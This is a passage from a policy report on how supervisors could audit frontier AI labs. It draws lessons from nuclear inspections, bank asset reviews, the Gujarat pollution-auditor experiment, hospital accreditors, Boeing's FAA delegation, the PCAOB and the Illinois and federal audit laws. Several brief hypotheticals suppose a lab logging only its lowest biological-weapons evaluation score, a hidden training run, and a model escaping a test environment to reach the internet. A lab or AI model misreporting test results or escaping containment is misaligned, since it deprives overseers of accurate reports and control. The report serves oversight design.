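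The example also shows a weakness in testing each group of items separately. The operator's best plan is to take almost all the material from one enriched cylinder and the rest from the plant's depleted uranium, to avoid touching a second enriched cylinder. The inspectors would have an 11.2 per cent chance of detecting this. A lab's failures may also be spread across several registers, so a supervisor who samples each register should also work out the chance of catching a problem that involves them all.

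### The euro area's 2014 asset quality review

The ECB checked whether the accounts of the euro area's largest banks were right before it took over their supervision in November 2014. The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) describes a review of 130 banks with €22 trillion in assets, which the ECB called unprecedented in scale. According to the ECB's *Assessment of 130 euro area banks in 2014*, the review took 12 months and involved 26 national supervisors and about 6,000 people.

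The ECB and the national supervisors first chose the loan portfolios most likely to contain large errors. They selected over 800, which made up 57 per cent of the banks' risk-weighted assets. Each bank handed over a "loan tape", a data file listing its loans with basic facts about each one. Reviewers ran automated checks on the tapes and looked for inconsistencies between the banks' own computer systems before they drew any sample.

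Within most portfolios, the reviewers grouped borrowers by risk and loan size, and drew more from the groups with larger and riskier loans. They then read 119,120 borrowers' files, some of which ran to hundreds of pages. A bank's regular auditor and day-to-day supervisor were not allowed to take part in its review.

For each file, the reviewers decided whether the bank had classified the loan correctly and, for many of the bad loans, whether it had set aside enough money for losses. Of the roughly 170,000 properties and ships securing the loans, they revalued the 105,000 that had no acceptable recent appraisal. These revaluations, together with adjustments for changes in market prices, lowered the total value of all 170,000 by about a tenth.

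Reviewers reclassified 6,094 borrowers as bad, about 12 per cent of those in the sample whom the banks had considered good. The share ranged from 6 per cent at German banks to 32 per cent at Slovenian ones. The sample contained unusually many risky borrowers, so 12 per cent is not an estimate for all the banks' loans.

The reviewers estimated the errors in unread files by projecting the results within each stratum. Suppose a stratum contains €1 billion of loans and the reviewers read files covering €200 million. For those loans, the bank has set aside €4 million too little, or 2 per cent of their value. The reviewers apply the same 2 per cent to the other €800 million, which adds €16 million, for a total correction of €20 million.

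Now suppose that €3 million of the €4 million came from one borrower who had committed an unusual fraud. If the reviewers treat this case as an anomaly and do not project it, they apply only 0.5 per cent to the unread loans, and the total correction falls to €8 million. A bank therefore has a strong reason to call its worst file an anomaly. The ECB allowed reviewers to flag anomalies, but they needed its central approval to override a projection on the grounds that the sample seemed unrepresentative.

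The review corrected the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion:

| Source of the correction | € billion |
|---|---|
| Files that reviewers read | 16.4 |
| Projection to unread files in the same portfolios | 10.3 |
| Checks on the banks' statistical models for losses | 16.2 |
| Revaluation of complex securities and derivatives | 4.6 |

Projecting the findings onto unread loans made the most difference where reviewers had read a small share of the loans. It added €1.6 billion to the €5.5 billion found in the files for large companies, and €5.6 billion to the €3.6 billion found for the larger of the small and medium-sized businesses.

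The ECB warned against extending the results to other portfolios, because it had chosen the ones it reviewed for their risk. If a bank had set aside too much for one portfolio and too little for another, the ECB also counted only the shortfall. The €47.5 billion is therefore probably higher than a neutral estimate would have been.

The reviewers attributed only 8 per cent of the increase from reading files to breaches of accounting rules, so the €47.5 billion correction also does not mean that the banks had misreported that amount. In many other cases, the rules allowed several methods and the ECB applied a stricter one. In the terms used for AI promises, the increase from reading files mostly concerned adequacy, with a small part concerning compliance.

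Still, the corrections nearly doubled the capital shortfall in the ECB's test of whether the banks could survive a severe recession. The shortfall was €11.2 billion with the banks' own starting figures and €21.9 billion with the corrected ones. The ECB's *Asset Quality Review Phase 2 Manual* (2023) keeps the same sequence of checking the data, sampling, reading files and projecting the results.

### Files that are missing from the register

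A reviewer can sample only the files on the list. Suppose a lab's register lists 200 grants of access to its model weights, but another ten engineers get in with a shared password. The reviewer could read all 200 files, find no exceptions and still not learn about the other ten engineers.

To find the ten engineers, she can run the auditors' completeness test, which starts from evidence outside the register. She would take names from the log of the storage system that holds the weights and look each one up in the register of grants. The engineers would appear in the log, perhaps all under one name with a suspicious number of sessions.

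The OCC similarly suggests that bank examiners check a bank's list of overdue loans by drawing loans at random from the bank's whole loan book and seeing whether the overdue ones appear on the list.

IAEA inspectors look for traces that an operator would find hard to remove. They wipe equipment and walls with very clean cloths, and laboratories analyse the dust, down to single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The composition of the uranium in a particle can show that a plant has handled material it never declared. The inspectors also sample their own hands and clothes before they go in, so that they don't mistake particles they brought with them for particles from the plant.

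In some plants, the agency also compares the operator's declarations with records from the agency's own equipment in near real time. The operator can then get confirmation that the two agree before an irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, since anyone may have copied them within minutes. A supervisor could ask for a similar check of the lab's list of completed tests against its computing logs before the lab publishes the weights.

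The sampling formula works in this direction too. If the reviewer draws 59 jobs at random from a lab's computing log and finds an entry for every one, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the jobs lack an entry. But a secret training run might be a single job among 10,000, and 59 random draws would have a 0.6 per cent chance of picking it. Large training runs use far more computing power than ordinary jobs, so she should look for an entry for every job that used more than a certain amount, and for a random sample of the rest.

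A reverse test is more reliable when the trace is more independent of the firm. The Wirecard case showed why reviewers should not rely on a copy of a bank statement supplied by the firm. A lab that rents its computers could ask the cloud provider to send usage records straight to the reviewer. A lab that owns its data centres holds both the register and the log, so someone who wanted to hide a job could delete it from both. The reviewer can make this harder by comparing several traces kept by different teams, such as the log, the electricity records and the finance department's figures.

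A reviewer can spot some gaps in the records without outside evidence to compare them against. If incident tickets are numbered consecutively and the list goes from 411 to 414, she should ask for 412 and 413. If the lab recorded about 30 exceptions to its safeguards every month but none in the month of a big launch, she should ask who kept the register that month.

### Which records to sample at an AI lab

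A lab's types of records differ greatly in number and in how much harm one faulty record could do. The table is based on a hypothetical lab that releases about 20 models a year and makes thousands of test runs.

| Population | Written test for each record | Independent trace | Sample or read all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | The lab finished every test that its framework requires before the release date | Model names on customers' invoices and in the logs of the servers that answer customers | Read all |
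| Evaluation runs | The reported score matches the model's raw answers, and the lab tested the same version that it released | Computing logs of every job that used the test software | Read all runs on severe risks; draw 299 of the rest |
| Safeguard exceptions, where the lab has switched off a filter for a customer or employee | A named person approved the exception beforehand, with a reason and an end date | The live settings that show which accounts have a filter switched off | Read all that involve biological, chemical or cyber risks; draw 59 of the rest |
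| Access grants to model weights | Someone with authority approved the grant before access began, and the person still needs it | Logs of the storage system; the personnel department's list of people who have left | Read all |
| Incident tickets | Staff graded the incident by the lab's own rule and told the right people on time | Alerts from monitoring systems, messages to staff on call and customer complaints | Read all that staff graded serious; draw 59 of those graded minor |

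The reviewer needs to check the register against the underlying records, and the records against the register. Suppose a lab runs a biological weapons evaluation on the same model five times, gets five different scores and enters only the lowest in its register. The entry passes the first check because the score matches the raw answers from that run. The second check turns up the other four jobs in the computing log. They may have an innocent explanation, such as a crash halfway through, so the reviewer should ask for their output before drawing a conclusion.

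A sample of 299 is good enough only for runs where an occasional error does little harm. If the lab made 4,000 routine runs and the reviewer finds no faults in the sample, up to about 40 of the runs could still be faulty. That may be acceptable for tests of a model's grammar, but the reviewer should read every test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, because missing even one faulty run there could do serious harm.

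A short program can compare every account that has a filter switched off with the register of safeguard exceptions and list the accounts with no entry, so the reviewer doesn't need a sample for that part of the test. She still has to read the reasons for the exceptions herself, because a program can confirm that a reason was entered but can't judge whether "customer request" justifies switching off a biological filter.

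Reviewers should draw a separate random sample of the incident tickets that staff graded minor. An engineer may mark a serious incident as minor to avoid waking a manager, and a reviewer who reads only the tickets graded serious will miss it. If she draws 59 of 3,000 minor tickets and one describes a model that reached the internet from a test environment, she should investigate it rather than count it as one exception in 59. She should read every ticket about that environment, find out who graded them and ask whether the lab has reported the incident to anyone outside.

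## Who does the checking, and who pays them

A reviewer who finds a serious incident among the minor tickets has a reason to understate it in her report if the lab hired her and can replace her next year. Public inspectors face less of this pressure, as do auditors whom someone other than the lab chooses and pays.

| | Public inspector | Auditor hired by the firm | Auditor assigned by a third body |
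|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The supervisor | The firm | A regulator, or a lottery it runs |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | The firm | Often the industry, through a common pool |
| What a harsh report may cost the checker | Little | The contract | Little |
| Usual weakness | Too few specialists, and lower pay than the firms offer | Reluctance to upset a client | Somebody has to run the scheme and keep it honest |

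In Britain's skilled person reviews, the regulator can choose the expert, but the firm pays. Industry money does no harm in itself. Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through compulsory fees, so a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the air and water. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

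Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.

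Engineers from independent colleges then visited the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which readings the engineers would repeat. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

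Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of airborne dust readings were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it.

| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
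| Engineers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors reported compliance than engineers did | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The new rules removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant where it had been assigned than at a plant under the old rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

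The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the overall effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

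The dirtiest plants improved most, while the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win more work even if engineers sometimes caught it. If the fee were too low, auditors could not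 afford to take the measurements.

Back-checks would be harder to interpret at AI companies than at textile plants, because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Back-checks would work best on a lab's dates, access logs and raw test scores. Suppose an auditor confirms 100 statements about such records, ten of them wrongly. A second team that rechecks 20 of the statements at random has about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten errors.

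### Repeating the inspections of hospital accreditors

Most American hospitals get their routine inspections from a private accreditor rather than the government. The hospital chooses the accreditor and pays its fee. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, accepts an approved accreditor's inspection in place of a government one. In 2021, 82 per cent of hospitals in Medicare, the programme for older people, qualified through private accreditation.

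CMS used to test the accreditors by sending state inspectors to repeat a sample of their inspections within 60 days. The state inspectors did not know what the accreditors had found. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the results for the last full year of these visits.

| Fiscal year 2019 | Hospitals | Home health agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections repeated | 99 | 84 |
| State inspectors found a serious deficiency | 48 | 8 |
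| Accreditor had missed a comparable deficiency | 42 | 7 |
| Official "disparity rate" (missed ÷ repeated) | 42% | 8% |
| Missed ÷ facilities with a serious deficiency | 88% | 88% |

Among both hospitals and home health agencies, accreditors missed something at seven out of eight of the places where the state found a serious problem, though eight home health agencies are too few for a precise figure. By the official rate, accreditors seem to have been about five times better at inspecting home health agencies, because those agencies had fewer serious problems to miss. This is largely because they treat patients at home and have no hospital building to inspect for fire safety. A supervisor who wants to know how good a checker is should therefore count only the cases where there was something to find.

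The comparison may also be unfair to the accreditors. CMS assumes that a problem the state found already existed when the accreditor inspected, up to 60 days earlier, but a fire door can break in that time. CMS warns that the disparity rate does not measure only the accreditor's performance. The rate also leaves out problems that the accreditor found and the state missed.

Over the same period, accreditors scored highly on CMS's other performance measures, which covered tasks such as notifying hospitals on time and keeping a database up to date. Their average scores for 2017 to 2019 ranged from 85 to 99 per cent. CMS later recognised that the measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected hospitals. A supervisor of AI auditors could easily make the same mistake by judging them on how many reports they deliver on time.

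CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they were still suspended when it published new rules in June 2026. It now sends observers to watch accreditors inspect instead. Under the new rules, an accreditor that scores badly has to publish a plan to improve (CMS, 2026). Observers can judge an inspector's skill and spare the hospital a second inspection. But inspectors may be more thorough when somebody is watching, as hospital staff seem to be, and an observer may miss the same faults as the inspector, such as a broken door, so a few surprise repeat inspections would still be useful.

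Some accreditors sell advice to the hospitals they inspect, including mock inspections with written reports, according to CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026). An accreditor that has just been paid to prepare a hospital has a conflict of interest if it then finds the hospital unprepared. CMS (2026) is banning such consulting in the months before re-accreditation, and most of the rule changes take effect in June 2027.

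### Boeing's employees as the regulator's checkers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers certify much of their own work. Selected Boeing employees review designs and tests on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing pays their salaries. Around the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people did this work, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

The FAA delegated more to Boeing as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA first gave Boeing responsibility for 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the employees with delegated authority who replied reported possible undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the survey to a committee of the House of Representatives.

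Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Delegating checks to Boeing's engineers was attractive because they understood the aircraft better than the FAA did. But the FAA also relied on Boeing to tell it which parts had changed, so it could not be sure which parts to check itself. A supervisor that lets a lab's own staff check a model should at least get a record of every change to the model and its safeguards directly from the lab's systems, so that it can decide for itself what to re-examine.

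Congress tightened the arrangement in 2020, in part by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it and by making managers who interfere with those employees risk penalties. For years the FAA issued the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX itself, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again. Boeing and the FAA would take alternate weeks. This also lets the FAA compare the faults that each finds, and a marked difference would be a warning.

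### Inspecting the audit firms

Before 2002, large American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review weeks after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accounts Andersen had approved. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services.

Congress responded by creating the PCAOB. Its money comes mainly from compulsory fees on listed companies, so the audit firms it inspects cannot cut its budget. The same law also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. But companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

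PCAOB inspectors read an auditor's working papers to check whether they support its opinion. Across all the firms they inspected, they found serious deficiencies in about 40 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The rates for the Big Four were much lower. Inspectors had again chosen many of these audits because they were risky. An auditor can also approve correct accounts without enough evidence, so a deficiency does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

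Reading the auditor's file costs less than repeating the whole audit, but it depends on what the auditor wrote down. If neither the client nor the auditor mentioned a secret loan, an inspector who reads the file will probably not discover it. The hospital inspectors could have found a similarly undisclosed problem because they inspected the building themselves.

The PCAOB also had trouble keeping its plans secret. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB staff who had moved to KPMG used contacts at the board to learn which KPMG audits it planned to inspect. KPMG employees then went back over the papers for some of those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, partly for this and partly for cheating on internal exams. Anyone who draws a sample of an AI auditor's work should share the list with only a few people and collect the files before telling the auditor which ones were chosen.

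There is some evidence that inspections improve audits. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let PCAOB inspectors in and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat, but it is consistent with that experiment's findings.

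### What the White House accord and Illinois require

The six companies in the White House accord have to hire their auditors by the end of this month. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who is qualified to carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore assess controls it had helped design, and two companies could both meet the accord's terms with audits of very different quality.

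Desai discloses that she runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments. Her firm would probably gain if the signatories adopted her proposals, which include minimum qualifications for assessors and accreditation where appropriate. That is a reason to be careful with the proposals, but readers can easily confirm the gap itself by reading the accord, which is two pages long.

Illinois has gone further and is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. The audit covers the developer's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, its reports on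 new models and the ban on misleading statements about risk.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result | Whether paid consulting counts as a financial interest; the lab chooses the auditor and can change it the next year |
| Competence | The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience of working with technical experts in frontier AI safety | Nobody licenses the auditors |
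| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab published | Any right to interview staff or test a model |
| Report | Whether the lab "substantially complied"; material deviations and the reasons for them; a detailed assessment of internal controls; methods, conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature | What makes a deviation "material" |
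| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days after the lab receives the report | When the auditor must finish |

The word "substantially" could let a serious lapse pass. Suppose a lab released 20 models in a year and finished its biological weapons tests on time for all but one. The auditor might call this substantial compliance even if the exception was the most capable of the 20. A good report would describe the exception whatever the overall verdict.

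The independence clause would mainly stop a lab from hiring a firm in which it owns shares or paying a bonus for a clean report. But it would not address auditors' desire to be hired again, which was the problem in Gujarat. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its autumn review, and a court would have to decide whether such a gift gives an auditor a financial interest.

A lab may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may ask for the report, but the lab can make the same redactions in their copy. So the state may learn no more than the public does, whereas the regulator in a British skilled person review reads the report unredacted.

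The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A thorough audit could cost more than the fine for skipping it, since the largest skilled person reviews cost several million pounds. Bad publicity would probably matter more to most labs than the fine.

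From 2027, Illinois will have part of what made the Gujarat scheme work, because large developers must share the state's costs of running the Act. The legislature could add the auditors' fees to those costs and let the state assign an auditor to each lab. The labs would still pay, but no lab could reward its auditor for a lenient report.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which would give a lab time to fix its records. But it would also make the lab a paying client of the auditor before the first official report, as happens when a hospital accreditor sells mock inspections. A lab should therefore use different firms for the trial and official audits.

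### Compliance reviews and assurance levels

The Illinois audit resembles the reviews that Aidan Homewood and colleagues explored in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). In these reviews, an outsider assesses whether a company is following its own framework. They consider who could conduct the review, what information the reviewer could use, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect decisions about models, and when to do the review. For each question, they suggest minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options.

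They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. A company might take more care to keep a promise if it knew somebody would look for the records. The drawbacks they consider are the fees, the risk that secrets leak and the damage to a company's reputation if the findings are bad. Damage to reputation is partly the purpose of a review, but a reviewer's mistake could also cause it, which is a good reason to let the company respond to a draft.

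A compliance review doesn't assess whether a lab's safety promises are adequate, so a lab that keeps weak promises will get a clean report. Customers may then believe that somebody has judged the model safe. The reviewer can reduce this risk by stating on the first page which questions the review did not cover.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a wider role for auditors. An auditor would use private information to verify a company's claims and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs a non-profit that promotes such audits.

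The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify claims continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

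The levels are useful because the word "audit" can describe very different amounts of work. For example, METR's review of the survey of 16 employees relied on summaries that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could veto publication. An auditor who took the original answers from the survey software would deserve more confidence, even if they reached the same conclusion as METR. Labeling each audit with its level would let readers see this difference without reading the whole method.

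A label could also mislead. A lab might advertise an AAL-2 audit of its biological safeguards even though nobody had examined its security. Each label should therefore state what the auditor examined, and someone other than the lab and its auditor should confirm the level. Otherwise, auditors who award high levels too easily may attract the most clients, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat.

### Missing standards, scarce experts and secrets

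Illinois expects auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those standards were written for company accounts. There is no agreement on how many hours of testing, or which methods, would justify an opinion on a frontier lab's safeguards, so critics can reasonably question what an auditor's signature would mean.

Financial auditing also began without full standards. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from American companies that sold shares to the public, but the accounting profession did not formally approve a set of auditing standards until 1948. In the meantime, McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, reported about $19 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors missed this partly because the profession did not yet require them to observe an inventory count or write to customers. So audits can begin before full standards exist,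 but the early ones may miss things that later seem obvious.

A compliance auditor can also begin with the lab's own framework and use financial auditors' tests of whether a record is genuine, complete and correctly dated. That would cover much of the Illinois audit. Auditors will have to wait longer to give opinions on adequacy, or state clearly that experts disagree. Desai mentions one attempt to fill the gap, in which the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a certification company, combine a standard examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

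The shortage of experts is harder to solve quickly. People who understand frontier models can usually earn more working for a lab than auditing one, and some auditors will hope to work for the lab they are auditing. The KPMG affair began when staff moved from the inspector to the firm it inspected. Making auditors wait a year or two before joining a lab they have audited would help, but it would also make the job less attractive.

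Checking frontier AI companies would take a manageable number of specialists. METR's investigation of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about half a person-year, so the same investigation at six labs would take about three person-years. Much of the rest of an audit needs fewer specialists. An accountant can compare release dates with test dates and call in an engineer only when a log looks strange. Desai recommends combining technical evaluators with people who know how to audit controls, though her firm would supply some of those people.

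A bigger difficulty is that, with so few auditors, the market may be too small for them to feel independent. By comparison, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in Gujarat in the first year. An AI auditor with two clients would lose half its income if one of them left. Paying auditors from a common pool would deal with this, but barring them from owning shares in the lab would not.

Labs also worry that every outsider with access could leak secrets or become a target for spies. This is a fair concern, especially about model weights. Illinois lets a lab require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them from copying material or taking notes.

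Such rules protect the lab but somewhat weaken the audit. An auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will struggle to defend a finding if the lab later disputes it, and nobody can inspect her work afterwards the way the PCAOB inspects audits. The Act requires the lab to keep the full report but doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers. A lab and its auditor could agree to store the papers at the lab, in a locked room or on an isolated computer, with a log of every visit and a seal to show tampering. A second checker could then read the papers without removing them from the building.

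### Who would oversee the auditors

Neither the accord nor Illinois creates an equivalent of the PCAOB. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would come closer. It would separate compliance from adequacy and treat companies differently according to their size.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
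|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own framework | The same audit, and an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

An official at the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organisations" to carry out the adequacy assessments. Each applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, report where its money comes from, and submit a plan covering its methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. The bill defines an adequate level of safety as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves the assessor a lot of room for judgement.

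The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also require the official to revoke an assessor's licence if, for example, the assessor lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or used methods that technology had made obsolete. The assessor would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

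This is a stronger incentive than anything in the Illinois Act, but it may encourage assessors to protect themselves. An assessor that lists 80 possible weaknesses in every report could nearly always show later that it had given a warning, but the developer would have trouble picking out the few urgent ones. The Commerce Department could address this by requiring assessors to rank their findings and giving them less credit for warnings near the bottom of a long list.

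The official would also have to find out if an assessor had been wrong, preferably before a catastrophe. Repeating a sample of the assessor's work, as state inspectors did with hospital accreditors, would show within months whether the work was sound.

If the bill became law, Illinois might accept it as a substitute for parts of its own scheme. The state can designate a federal law for this purpose if, among other conditions, the law requires audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

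Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a different overseer, an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms, fines them and can expel them from the business. The SEC, a public agency, oversees it and has to approve most of its rules.

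An industry body could offer salaries closer to what the labs pay and change its rules faster than a legislature could. It would also know the technology well. These advantages matter because the EU's AI Office finds it hard to recruit.

FINRA's record is mixed, however. In 2009 its own review found that it had received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford years before his multibillion-dollar fraud collapsed. Stanford ran the fraud through a firm that FINRA supervised, but examiners had been unsure whether the investments he sold were within their remit. An AI body could be similarly unsure about, for example, a model that a lab uses only internally.

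The small number of frontier AI companies would also be a problem. No single broker can do FINRA much harm by threatening to withhold its fees, but a body with six members might depend on each for a sixth of its budget. The largest labs could also write rules that suit them and burden smaller rivals. An AI version would therefore need the parts of FINRA's design that industry finds less attractive, including membership that companies cannot give up while they sell frontier models, fees they cannot withhold and a public agency that can reject the rules.

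A licensing office or an industry body could run a small version of the Gujarat scheme. If it had approved four auditors, it would assign them to the six labs at random each year, barring any auditor from a lab it had recently advised, and pay them from a pool. A different auditor would repeat a fifth of the checks at each lab, and the overseer would read the working papers wherever the two disagreed. With only four auditors, each would soon be checking the others' work regularly, and they might agree to be lenient with one another. The overseer should therefore employ a few engineers to repeat some of the checks that both auditors had passed.

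## What happens after a finding

When a checker shows that a lab has broken a promise, the lab still has to fix the practice. Supervisors record the failure as a finding and keep the finding open until they are satisfied with the fix. Some close findings too early, while others leave them open for years without forcing the firm to act.

### From finding to closure

Suppose a lab says its staff respond to monitoring alerts within 30 minutes at any hour. An inspector triggers a test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and nobody responds until 8 a.m.

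The supervisor grades the finding by how much harm the weakness could cause and how soon. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, uses two grades, "matters requiring attention" (MRAs) and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention" (MRIAs). A model that had escaped from a test environment could do a lot of damage in five hours, so this finding would deserve the more urgent grade.

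The supervisor then writes to the lab, stating what the inspector saw, which promise it contradicts, what the lab must achieve and by when. The lab can usually choose the method, since it knows its own systems better than the supervisor does. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out how examiners of American national banks should issue, communicate and follow up findings.

The lab replies with a plan that names the person responsible and explains the cause. If the engineer on call that Sunday had left the company in May, adding a new name to the rota would fix the problem for only one night, but linking the rota to the personnel department's list of leavers would stop it from recurring.

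Once the lab reports that the repair is complete, the supervisor asks for the alert logs since then and runs its own test. Suppose staff still miss one alert in five. A single test alert would get a prompt response 80 per cent of the time, but if the supervisor sets off 14 alerts at random hours over several weeks, the chance that staff respond to all of them in time is only 4.4 per cent.

If the lab misses the deadline or fails the test, the supervisor escalates. It might write to the board, then seek a signed agreement, then issue a public order, and finally impose fines or limits on the business. Escalation is one of three principles the OCC (2026) applies to enforcement against banks. The other two are to tailor the action to the bank and to demand only the corrections essential to fixing the problem.

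### How closure goes wrong

A busy supervisor may accept a new policy document as proof that the lab has fixed the problem. But a well-written "Alert Response Policy" that promises a response within 30 minutes doesn't show whether staff respond that quickly on Sunday nights, because the old policy made the same promise. Westpac similarly counted recommendations as implemented "from a design standpoint".

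Extended deadlines are harder to spot because each extension may be reasonable. An engineer falls ill, then a supplier is late, then a launch takes priority. After four 90-day extensions, the repair is almost a year late, but the lab's progress report may still show it on schedule. The supervisor should keep the original date in every report and require a more senior official to approve each extension.

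Closure figures can also mislead. Suppose a supervisor has 50 findings and in a year closes 40 of them, or 80 per cent, because the firms say they have fixed the problems. It then tests ten of those 40 repairs at random, and three fail. Probably about 12 of the 40 repairs don't work, and the firms have fixed only about 28 of the 50 problems, or 56 per cent. A supervisor should publish the number of repairs it has tested alongside the number of findings it has closed.

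### Silicon Valley Bank

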